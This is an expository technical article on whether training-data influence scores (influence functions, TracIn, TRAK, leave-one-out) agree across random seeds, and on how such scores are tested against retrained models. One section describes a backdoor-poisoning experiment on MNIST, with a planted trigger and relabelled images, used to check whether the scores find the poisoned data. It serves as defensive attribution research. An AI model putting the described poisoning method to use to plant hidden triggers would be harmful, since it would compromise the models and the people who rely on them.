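# How stable training-data influence scores are across seeds, architectures and model sizes

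## What an influence score measures and how its stability is tested

Training data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's output back to examples in its training data. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, an auditor might use them to find out which training documents led to that answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied such methods to language models with up to 52 billion parameters to learn whether the models splice together passages from the training set or combine stored knowledge in new ways.

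Each method gives every training example an influence score, a number estimating how that example changed a model's output on one query (the prompt and answer being examined). With a million training documents, one query yields a million scores, so the auditor will probably read only the highest-scoring documents.

Often an auditor can compute influence scores only for an open model (the proxy model) but wants to draw a conclusion about a different one (the target model). Scores may not carry over from proxy to target even when the two models are nearly identical because, as *f-INE* (2025) points out, the scores are affected by randomness in training.

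### Leaving one example out

The most direct measure of influence is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output after retraining without one example. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) describes a procedure that trains the model on all the data and records its loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) on the query. The procedure then deletes one example, retrains with the same settings and initial weights, and records the loss again. The effect is the second loss minus the first, so a positive value means the example had helped.

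Their example uses four second-hand chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and stand 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the 3 kg chair, the line predicts 100 cm, so leaving that chair out raises the prediction by about 5 cm.

Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for a language model, because a million documents would require a million retrainings. It also handles repetition badly. If the training set holds two copies of a medical leaflet, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, so both get an effect near zero even if the leaflet shaped the answer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raised this objection. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes the leave-one-out effect as an increasingly disputed target,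 because it misses such group effects and because retraining itself introduces random changes.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the gradients and curvature of the trained model, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea into deep learning from robust statistics. Instead of deleting example z, they consider a tiny change in its weight in the training objective. Calculus gives the rate at which the best parameters shift in response, and from that the rate at which the loss on query q shifts:

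influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight. In the version above, which Sindlinger and colleagues also use, a positive score means the example is helpful.

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the training gradient. It has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss on z changes as that parameter changes. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so removing it would barely shift the parameters. The first factor, ∇L(q), is the query gradient. It has the same form, and it converts a shift in the parameters into a change in the query's loss. A parameter that doesn't affect the query's loss adds nothing to the score, however much removing z would shift it.

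The formula places the inverse of the Hessian H between the two gradients. H is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Koh and Liang interpret its inverse as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, so removing z moves them much less than the same training gradient would where the loss is nearly flat. For example, in a one-parameter model with a query gradient of 2 and a training gradient of 3, the score is 1 if the curvature is 6 and 100 if the curvature is 0.06.

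The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks usually have some completely flat directions, in which case H has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Developers also tend to stop training before the minimum, which can leave directions that curve downwards and flip the sign of their contribution. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 10 barely changes, from 1/10 to 1/10.01, while the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99.

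The choice of λ therefore determines how much the flat directions count. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that damping amounts to a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. This is one reason influence functions may approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining. Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation with no negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

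The remaining obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its own block of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, each with about 16 million entries in this example. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction defined by the two matrices and adds the damping to those estimates.

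### Scores without a Hessian

The gradient dot product leaves out curvature. It multiplies the training gradient and the query gradient entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive result means that a training step on z would also lower the loss on q (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) used gradients of the output instead of the loss. They interpreted the product as the similarity of two inputs, meaning how much an update that changes the output on one also changes it on the other.

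Gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so the score falls between −1 and 1. This prevents an odd document from ranking high on many lists just because its gradient is very large.

In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the fall in the query's loss at every training step that used z. Since that would mean replaying the whole run, the practical form of Garima and colleagues computes the gradient dot product at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate and sums the results. Two copies of the medical leaflet get equal scores under this form, whereas their leave-one-out effects are both almost zero.

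TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as linear in its parameters, shortens each gradient by multiplying it with a random matrix, and applies an approximate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the result. It usually averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, partly because models also differ by seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. The training data can't explain differences that come only from the seed, and averaging smooths them out.

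### Testing scores against retrained models

Park and colleagues also proposed a test that applies to scores from any method. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between outputs predicted from influence scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 for some query. The output measured is the model's log-odds for the correct answer, so higher is better. An analyst draws three subsets of two examples each and trains a model on each.

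| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

The scores rank the best subset first but swap the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. A perfect ordering would give 1 and a reversed one −1. Rank correlation depends only on order, so the sums and the outputs can be on different scales.

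A real test is much larger. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each holding half of the training data, and trained five models on each to average out chance differences between runs. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries. The test remains standard, and the attribution library *Bergson* (2026) includes it even though it requires hundreds of retrainings.

The LDS assumes that effects add up. With the two leaflets, a subset containing one copy may do as well as a subset containing both, but the sum counts the second copy in full. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that summing individual scores can miss joint effects. The LDS also cannot evaluate scores for one specific checkpoint, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. It tests them against new models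 trained with the same recipe, whereas an auditor is usually interested in one particular model.

### What can differ between two models

Two models trained on the same data can still differ in their initial weights, the order of their training examples, and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). K and Søgaard changed these one at a time. Models can differ more widely in the design of the network. Zhang and colleagues separate the architecture family, such as the transformer or the ResNet (a type of image network), from the settings within a family, such as depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of each layer).

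Parameter count follows from depth and width, but comparisons across model sizes often change the amount of training data too. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained their language models on the same kind of text but increased the amount in proportion to model size, which is common practice.

Gradients can't be compared directly between models that differ in seed, architecture or size. A model with 57 million parameters and one with 760 million have gradients of different lengths, and even in two copies of one architecture trained with different seeds, the same parameter may have a different function. Influence scores can be compared because each model produces one number per training example.

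Influence scores from different models are comparable only if the analyst computed them the same way. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a 2026 paper on counterfactual specifications, shows that a score depends on the behaviour measured, the imagined change to the data and the assumed training process. If one set of scores measures loss and the other log-odds, or if the damping differs, some of the disagreement comes from the analyst's choices rather than from the models.

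### Three meanings of stability

Researchers use "stability" for the answers to three separate questions.

To test whether two models give the same influence scores, a researcher picks a query, scores every training example under both models and correlates the two lists. The result is called score agreement. K and Søgaard trained models from four seeds and averaged the agreement over the six pairs of models and over queries. They reported two correlation coefficients and the overlap between the top tenths of the two lists, which would be about 10% for unrelated lists. The choice of measure matters because most documents have little to do with any given query, so their scores may be near zero and in more or less random order. Two models can then agree on the ten documents an auditor would read but have a low rank correlation over the full set of a million documents.

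Score agreement compares scores from the same attribution method. Two methods can each give similar scores across seeds and still disagree, because they define influence differently. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) draws this distinction between influence functions and TracIn.

To test whether one model's scores predict how another model responds to changed data, the researcher computes an LDS with scores from the first model, the proxy, and outputs from retrained copies of the second, the target. Khaddaj and colleagues ran this test with TRAK scores from small image classifiers and the losses of the largest classifier. The test requires retraining the target on chosen subsets of its training data, which an outsider cannot do with a closed model, one whose weights and training data are not public.

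A proxy can do well on this test even if its scores agree poorly with the target's own scores. If both sets of scores correlate at 0.3 with the target's true responses and their errors are unrelated, the two sets correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, although they predict the target equally well. Conversely, two models' scores can agree closely but predict badly if they contain the same error.

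Two models' influence scores can differ for individual documents and still support the same conclusion. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a leaflet, one from a hospital's website and one from a charity's. The hospital copy scores 3 and the charity copy 0 under one model, and the scores are reversed under a second, so the leaflet's total is 3 under both. Totals may be enough for an auditor who only wants to establish that a model's medical answers draw more on patient forums than on journals. *From Behavior to Provenance* adds up the scores of all training examples that came from the same generating mechanism, then compares the stability of these totals with that of the individual rankings.

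How closely two models' scores need to agree depends on the claim. A publisher seeking payment for one book needs that book's score to be similar in both models. A claim comparing the total scores of forums and journals can remain true even if many documents change rank within each group. But if the two totals are close, a small change in the scores can reverse which is larger, even when the models' scores correlate strongly.

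## Retraining the same small network with a new seed

In 2021, K and Søgaard measured how much influence scores differ between models with the same architecture, size and training set. They used very small networks, which let them calculate actual leave-one-out effects as well as estimates that take less compute.

### Seven scores on two easy tasks

K and Søgaard trained simple convolutional networks (networks that scan an image for local patterns) on two tasks. The networks learned to separate handwritten zeros from ones in one task, with 1,000 training images from the MNIST collection, and the letters A and B in the other, with about 800 training images from a similar collection, CoMNIST. Each task used 200 test images as the queries, and the networks classified 95% to 100% of images correctly.

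K and Søgaard compared six pairs of models for each kind of change (initial weights, data order and batch size). They tested leave-one-out effects, influence functions, gradient dot products, gradient cosine, and TracIn in both its ideal form and its checkpoint form, which used one saved model per epoch (a full pass through the data). They also tested representer point selection, which measures how similar two images' representations are in the network's last hidden layer and weights that similarity by how strongly the training image's loss depends on the network's output.

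The table gives the Pearson correlation between two models' scores on MNIST, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion. The last column instead gives the overlap between the top 10% of each set when only the initial weights change.

| Score | New initial weights | New data order | New batch size | Top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 19% |
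| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.574 | 0.354 | – | 55% |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 56% |
| Representer point selection | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 | 59% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 55% |

Leave-one-out effects barely agree from one seed to the next, and the same is true of influence functions. Agreement is even lower on CoMNIST, where their correlations across initial weights are 0.008 and 0.000, respectively. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, which is possible for a network this small, so approximating it can't be the reason for the low agreement. They did find that small changes in the damping altered the influence functions a great deal.

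The top tenths of the influence-function rankings still overlap by 26% between seeds, well above the 10% expected of unrelated lists. This may be because the same unusual images get large scores in every run, but with varying signs. If each image's score had the same size in every run but a random sign, the correlation would be zero and the overlap would be 50%.

The high correlations at the bottom of the table also need some discounting. Training on an A tends to push the output towards A for every image, so gradient cosine is likely to be positive for images of the query's letter and negative for the others. A score that only separated two equally common letters, and ordered the images within each at random, would reach a rank correlation of 0.75 and a top-tenth overlap of 20%. On CoMNIST, gradient cosine had a Pearson correlation of 0.963, a rank correlation of 0.824 and an overlap of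 35% between models with different initial weights. The two models' scores therefore agree much more on which letter matters than on which images do.

### An unstable standard of truth

The leave-one-out result matters most because researchers commonly judge methods that need less compute by how well they reproduce leave-one-out effects. If those effects correlate at 0.043 between seeds, an estimator that matched one run perfectly would seem very inaccurate when checked against a run with a different seed.

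It also means that a stable score can't accurately estimate these effects. Gradient cosine ranks the images in much the same way whatever the seed, so it can capture only the part of the leave-one-out effect that all runs share. Over many seeds, the average correlation between a fixed list of scores and the effects in a single run can be no higher than √0.043, or about 0.21.

K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining should no longer serve as the gold standard, arguing that the definition makes sense only for convex problems, where training has a single best solution. That goes a little too far. With the seed fixed, the leave-one-out effect is well defined for that run, and the instability shows only that it doesn't carry over to other runs. Later work suggests that there is also a shared effect underneath the noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this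 with a small network trained on measurements of concrete. The paper's predictions of the average output after removing one example reached a correlation of almost 90% with the real averages, but only once each average covered hundreds of seeds.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured how much noise a new seed adds by retraining models many times on random halves of the training data. They divided the variance in a query's output due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of half. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio was 3.43, so the seed affected the output more than the choice of 25,000 training images did. Removing a single image must have a far smaller effect than swapping half the data, while the seed noise stays about the same.

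The ratio was only 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2, two older language models that Vary and colleagues fine-tuned from fixed pretrained weights. Starting every run from the same weights probably explains much of the difference, so we can infer little from these low ratios about language models pretrained separately.

The same noise affects the LDS, even with the five retrained models per subset that Park and colleagues used. With five models, a ratio of 3.43 would limit even perfect predictions to a correlation of about 0.77, according to the formula of Vary and colleagues.

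### Why an example's influence changes between runs

K and Søgaard traced the instability to two things that the usual definition of influence leaves out. One is the rest of the training set. They drew a decision boundary (the line where a classifier switches from one class to the other) with two neighbouring training points of the same class. As with the two copies of the medical leaflet, removing either point alone changes very little, but removing both moves the boundary completely.

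This redundancy exists even in convex problems, where the seed has no effect on the solution. In a neural network, it interacts with the order of the data. The triangle seen first in training may lower the loss so much that its neighbour can lower it only a little further, so ideal TracIn can give the first one more credit. Reshuffling the data can move that credit to the other. This helps explain why ideal TracIn is so sensitive to data order, scoring 0.354 compared with 0.849 for checkpoint TracIn.

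*f-INE* later trained a small network on MNIST twice, with the same data in the same order except that the first two images of one class were swapped. One of these images had a high influence score when it came earlier and a much lower one when it came later. Across several random shuffles, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all picked out inconsistent sets of influential examples.

The other missing factor is the state of the model when it trains on the example. Suppose that in one run the query's loss has already fallen to 0.01 before the model trains on a certain image of a handwritten 1. A training step on that image can then lower the loss by at most 0.01. In another run, the loss is still 0.6 at that point, and a step on the same image lowers it to 0.4. The image's influence is therefore at least twenty times as large in the second run. For this reason, K and Søgaard expressed influence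 as conditional on the current weights.

Leave-one-out retraining mixes these effects. If an example first appears at step 50, deleting it changes the weights at every step from then on, and so changes how all the later examples update the model. The final difference in loss includes those indirect changes as well as the example's own contribution.

### Averaging over 20 models

K and Søgaard reasoned that if influence depends on the model's state, the useful quantity is its average over the states that training is likely to produce, which they called expected influence. To estimate it, they trained 20 models with different initial weights and data orders, scored every training image under each model, and averaged each image's scores. They then repeated this with 20 new models and compared the two lists of averages. As a baseline, they compared the scores from 50 pairs of single models.

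Averaging helped a lot for five of the seven scores. On MNIST, it raised the correlation for checkpoint TracIn from 0.811 to 0.939 and the top-tenth overlap from 62% to 82%. For gradient cosine, the correlation rose from 0.929 to 0.996 and the overlap from 62% to 89%. Ideal TracIn on CoMNIST had the largest gain in correlation, from 0.241 to 0.820, but its top-tenth overlap reached only 38%. On MNIST, ideal TracIn's correlation rose from 0.411 to 0.667 while its overlap fell from 22% to 19%. An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring examples could miss much of the improvement.

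Averaging scores over 20 models did not make influence functions more stable. On MNIST, the correlation between two such averages was 0.005, compared with 0.008 between single models. On CoMNIST, the correlation between averages was −0.011. For leave-one-out effects, averaging raised the correlation from 0.238 to 0.595 on MNIST, but it stayed near zero on CoMNIST.

The leave-one-out baseline of 0.238 is unexpectedly high. It comes from changing the initial weights and the data order together, but K and Søgaard got only 0.043 and 0.112 from changing them separately. The rank correlations are close (0.050, against 0.037 and 0.046), so a few extreme scores probably raised the Pearson correlation. Six pairs of models are too few to estimate it reliably. Using 0.238 instead of 0.043 would raise the ceiling for a seed-independent score from 0.21 to 0.49.

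Because it is an average, expected influence describes a training recipe rather than a single model, as the LDS does. This makes it useful to a developer deciding what data to keep for the next run. However, the mean hides how much an example's influence varies, and later methods, such as *f-INE*, include that variation in their definition of influence.

### How much averaging should help

A formula from psychology gives a rough idea of how many models an average needs. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions, and here each training run plays the part of a question. If the scores from two single runs correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of k runs should correlate at

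r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula above follows from treating each run's scores as a part common to all runs plus noise specific to that run. If the total variance is 1, the common part has variance r, because it is all that two runs share, and the noise has variance 1 − r. Averaging k runs leaves the common part unchanged and divides the noise variance by k. The correlation between two such averages is the common variance divided by the total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to the formula.

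Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for statistically interchangeable test questions. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, proved that for long tests the formula also holds when the questions are drawn at random from one large pool, provided their errors are uncorrelated. Separate training runs with random seeds fit these conditions fairly well.

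K and Søgaard did not make this calculation. The predictions below come from putting their single-run correlations into the formula with k = 20.

| Score and data | Two single runs | Predicted for averages of 20 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine, MNIST | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Representer point selection, CoMNIST | 0.500 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Checkpoint TracIn, MNIST | 0.811 | 0.988 | 0.939 |
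| Ideal TracIn, CoMNIST | 0.241 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| Ideal TracIn, MNIST | 0.411 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| Leave-one-out effect, MNIST | 0.238 | 0.862 | 0.595 |
| Influence function, MNIST | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.005 |

For ideal TracIn on CoMNIST, the predicted correlation is 20 × 0.241 / (1 + 19 × 0.241) = 4.82 / 5.579, or about 0.86, which is close to the observed 0.820. Leave-one-out effects on MNIST have almost the same single-run correlation and the same predicted value, but the observed correlation was only 0.595.

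The formula can overestimate the correlation between averages when runs differ in scale. It assumes that every run contributes equally to the average, but a run with unusually large scores will dominate it. If one run in each set of 20 has scores ten times as large as the rest, and the single-run correlation is 0.238, the two averages would correlate at about 0.69 instead of the predicted 0.86. Differences in scale would explain why the prediction is so accurate for gradient cosine, whose scores always lie between −1 and 1. Influence functions are especially prone to this problem because one nearly flat direction in the loss can make a run's scores enormous. Rescaling each run's scores before averaging would be a simple test of this explanation.

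Differences between queries have a similar effect. The published correlations are averages over 200 queries, and the formula rises steeply at first and then levels off. If half the queries had a single-run correlation of 0.476 and the other half had zero, the mean would again be 0.238. Averaging 20 runs would raise the first half to 0.95 and leave the other half at zero, for a mean of 0.47.

Chance also affects the observed figures in the table. All 200 queries share the same 40 models, so each figure comes from a single comparison between two sets of runs.

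Vary and colleagues had more success applying the same principle, that noise variance shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, to the LDS of averaged influence scores. They measured the noise directly from the differences between individual models' predictions, instead of inferring it from an average correlation. For most of the methods they tested, two models were enough to forecast the LDS of larger sets to within 0.008, but one noisy version of TRAK needed five. The principle therefore seems sound, and the errors in the predictions above seem to come more from using a single summary figure for each method.

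For influence functions, the formula implies that 20 runs are too few. Starting from a correlation of 0.008, an average would need about 760 runs to reach 0.86, even assuming the 0.008 isn't due to chance.

### Finding poisoned examples

Scores can agree between seeds and still be wrong, so K and Søgaard also ran a test with a known answer. They used backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger. They added a trigger pattern to 100 MNIST training images of zeros and relabelled them as ones. A network trained on this data learns to classify a zero with the trigger as a one. When it does so on a new image, the poisoned training images should be the most influential.

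The experiment used 20 models trained on the poisoned data to compute expected influence for 100 test images of 0 carrying the trigger. The average score of the poisoned images was then compared with the averages for clean 0s and clean 1s. On MNIST, all seven scores distinguished the poisoned group. On CoMNIST, only gradient cosine and the two forms of TracIn did, according to the discussion of the results.

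The paper is inconsistent about how well gradient cosine detects poison. The caption of its stability table lists representer point selection, the gradient dot product and gradient cosine as the most stable scores and also the worst at detecting poison. The introduction also lists gradient cosine among the failures on one dataset. But in the figure with the poisoning results, and in the text that discusses it, gradient cosine is among the successes. The caption suggests that the most stable scores are the least useful, but if the figure is right, gradient cosine is a clear exception. The discussion of the figure is probably more reliable, because it covers the results for each dataset.

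The influence functions' success on MNIST is surprising, because their averaged scores for individual images showed no agreement between two sets of 20 models. But the poisoning test is much easier to pass, since it compares group means over 100 queries. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in these means, and the poisoned images also share the trigger with the queries. A score could pass this test and still be useless for deciding which of two poisoned images mattered more.

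Even group-level detection is harder with fewer test examples to average over. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues started from a single poisoned test example, and even EK-FAC could not reliably connect the model's behaviour on it to the poisoned part of the training data.

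## Influence as a change in the distribution over training runs

K and Søgaard took the disagreement between seeds as a reason to stop using leave-one-out retraining as the gold standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, instead treats leave-one-out effects as sound but noisy, and includes the variation between runs in its definition of influence. The same data and settings can produce many different models, and the seed determines which one results. Removing an example changes how likely each model is, and the example's influence is the size of that change.

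### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

To measure this directly, an experimenter would train many models on the full data with different seeds, train many more without the example, and record each model's output on the query. This would give two distributions of outputs, which can differ in several ways. Mean influence is the average output with the example minus the average without it. Variance influence is the variance of the outputs without the example minus the variance with it, so it is positive if including the example makes the outputs vary less between runs. Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

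Suppose the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 when the model trains on the full dataset. The Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is the square root of the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations.

| Example removed | Mean output | Standard deviation | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
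|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 4.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 8 | 2.0 |

Example A has more influence when measured by the mean, and example B has more by the other two measures. Wasserstein influence captures both kinds of change, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an example is helpful or harmful.

The same thing happens in the paper's one-dimensional regression, where small networks fit a curve to a few dozen points. For the chosen query, the most influential point is x30 when judged by the mean but x31 when judged by Wasserstein distance, so two analysts could correctly name different top examples. Removing x31 shifts the average prediction only modestly, but it makes the predictions of different runs spread much further apart.

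The paper also ranked 20 random groups of training examples by each kind of influence, measured by retraining. On a dataset of concrete measurements, the mean and Wasserstein rankings shared 47% of their top tenth, and on MNIST they shared 54%. The mean and variance rankings shared only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. On the concrete data, groups moved a total of 129.7 places between the mean and variance rankings. Two random orderings of 20 items differ by 133 places on average, so a group's effect on the mean is almost useless for predicting its effect on the variance.

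The usual LDS can't detect this difference, because it averages the outputs of the retrained models for each subset and so tests only mean influence. When the paper substituted the other two measures, only unrolled differentiation, a method that follows the training run step by step, predicted changes in variance well. Influence functions had some success on MNIST in identifying images whose removal reduced the variance, which retraining confirmed.

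### How influence functions follow from training

Unrolled differentiation keeps a running record of how the current weights would differ if one training example had counted for slightly less. The record, r, starts at zero. Leaving out constants for the batch and dataset sizes, it changes at each training step as follows:

r_new = r − ηHr + ηg

Here η is the learning rate, H is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and g is the example's gradient, or zero if the example isn't in the batch. The last term adds the direct effect of using the example. The middle term shrinks the accumulated difference, because training on the other examples partly reverses it.

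The one-parameter model from the first section has a training gradient of 3, a curvature of 6 and a query gradient of 2. If every step uses all the data and the learning rate is 0.1, r goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and 0.487, and settles at 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the query gradient gives 1, which is the influence function's score. If the curvature is 0.06 instead, r should settle at 50, for a score of 100, but r is only about 23 after 100 steps. The influence function gives the score that unrolled differentiation would reach if training went on long enough, which can take a very long time in a nearly flat direction.

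*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a version of this for neural networks trained on random batches. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth with bounded gradients and curvature, that the weights and r stay bounded, and that the run ends at a local minimum rather than a saddle point. The learning rate must shrink fast enough for the noise from random batches to die out, but slowly enough for training to reach a minimum. Around the minima, the example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions, the curvature in every other direction must exceed some fixed positive value, and gradient descent with very small steps must converge quickly enough.

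Under these conditions, r converges to the influence function at the minimum the run reached, plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the run's history. Unlike the usual derivation, this one doesn't assume a single best solution. Two seeds can reach minima with different influence functions, and each set of scores can be correct for its own run.

In the paper's test on the concrete data, the changes predicted by the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training and agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The component along the flat directions hardly affected the outputs. These results support the theorem for small networks trained to convergence. They are weaker evidence for large language models, whose training usually stops early and whose loss has many directions that are nearly but not exactly flat.

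The same formula follows from a second theorem in the paper, which doesn't require tracking the weights through training. The theorem assumes that the final weights are random draws from a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with lower loss are more likely. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss weights, shifting each model's weights by its influence function becomes the best small adjustment for imitating training without the example.

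An analyst can train several models on the full data, shift each model's weights by its influence function, and compare the outputs before and after. This avoids retraining without the example, but the predicted shifts must be the right size as well as in the right order. EK-FAC can get the size wrong by a large factor, which a rank correlation wouldn't reveal, so the paper rescales its scores. The published version also reports better data pruning for vision transformers.

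### Leave-one-out effects after many runs

The paper's leave-one-out experiment used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements. The experimenters used unrolled differentiation to predict what each model would output without a given example, then retrained without that example, using new, unrelated seeds. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. It reached almost 90% only when the outputs were averaged over hundreds of seeds, because the average outputs for different removals differed by tiny amounts.

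A larger dataset could require far more runs. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues measured 3.43 times as much variance from the seed as from the choice of which half of the data to train on. If the effects of the 50,000 training images add up, the variance from the choice of half is 12,500 times the variance of the individual leave-one-out effects (a quarter of the number of images). The seed variance is then about 43,000 times the variance of those effects. As a rough estimate, an experimenter using unrelated seeds would need 43,000 retrainings per deleted image just to make the noise as small as the signal.

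Using the same seed to train with and without the example can reduce the number of runs needed, because random variation shared by the two runs cancels out when one output is subtracted from the other. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran such a test with GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103 and picked 50 at random for removal before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for 2,550 runs in all.

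Within a seed, all 51 runs had the same initial weights and data order. Li and colleagues also kept the batches aligned, so deleting a sequence shrank its batch from eight sequences to seven without moving any later sequence into a different batch. They averaged the measured effects over the 50 seeds and the influence scores over the 50 full-data models. For each of 487 queries, they then computed the rank correlation between scores and effects across the 50 removed sequences.

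LoRIF, a method for computing influence functions with compressed gradients, had an average correlation of 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408). LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses gradients less efficiently, had 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals come from resampling the queries, so they don't include the uncertainty from testing only 50 removals on one small dataset.

A correlation of 0.4 is well above the near-zero agreement K and Søgaard found between single runs, and because the sequences were chosen at random, it doesn't depend on a few obvious cases. It is still well below 1. Some of the gap may be noise that remains after averaging 50 seeds, and some is probably error in the influence functions, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

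### Noise in the LDS

An LDS has the same problem of separating a bad prediction from a noisy answer. Vary and colleagues started with the retrained models. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to variance between subsets, averaging R models per subset lowers the measured correlation from its true value ρ to

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the limit of 0.77 on perfect predictions with five models per subset falls to 0.48 with one and rises to 0.92 with 20. For BERT and GPT-2, where λ was much lower, five models already allow scores of 0.98 and 0.96. An LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 can therefore indicate a better method than an LDS of 0.45 on GPT-2. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that a simple conversion gives nearly the same results for rank correlation.)

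They correct for the noise by measuring its variance and subtracting it. Two models trained on the same subset with different seeds differ only by chance, so their differences can be used to estimate the seed variance. Suppose that the averages of two models have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and that 1.7 of this is seed noise, which leaves 1 for the signal. If the influence scores have a measured correlation of 0.3 with these averages, the corrected correlation is 0.3 × √(2.7/1), or about 0.49.

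Influence scores are also noisy, because they come from particular trained models and often involve random projections or sampling. Averaging scores from E models reduces this noise in the same way, with E in place of R. Noise in the scores makes the method itself worse, and an analyst limited to one model has to accept it. The analyst should, however, correct for noise in the retrained outputs, because it only makes the method look worse than it is.

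The number of subsets also matters, because rank correlation computed from only a few is biased towards zero. When the true correlation is low, the formula that Vary and colleagues use implies a shortfall of about 20% with four subsets and 1% with 100. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, because it affects each query in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, a corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the usual one from 96.

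Vary and colleagues could also reproduce the standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings by correcting for seed noise. This makes it more practical to check whether influence scores predict the average effect of changing the data, but the test is no more informative about a single model, because the correction removes what is specific to each run.

### Telling runs with an example from runs without it

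*f-INE* (ICLR 2026) defines an example's influence by how easily an observer could tell training runs that included it from runs that didn't. The observer sees a measurement such as the model's loss on the query and guesses whether the example was in the training data. The idea comes from privacy auditing, where the aim is to make this guess as hard as possible for any person's record.

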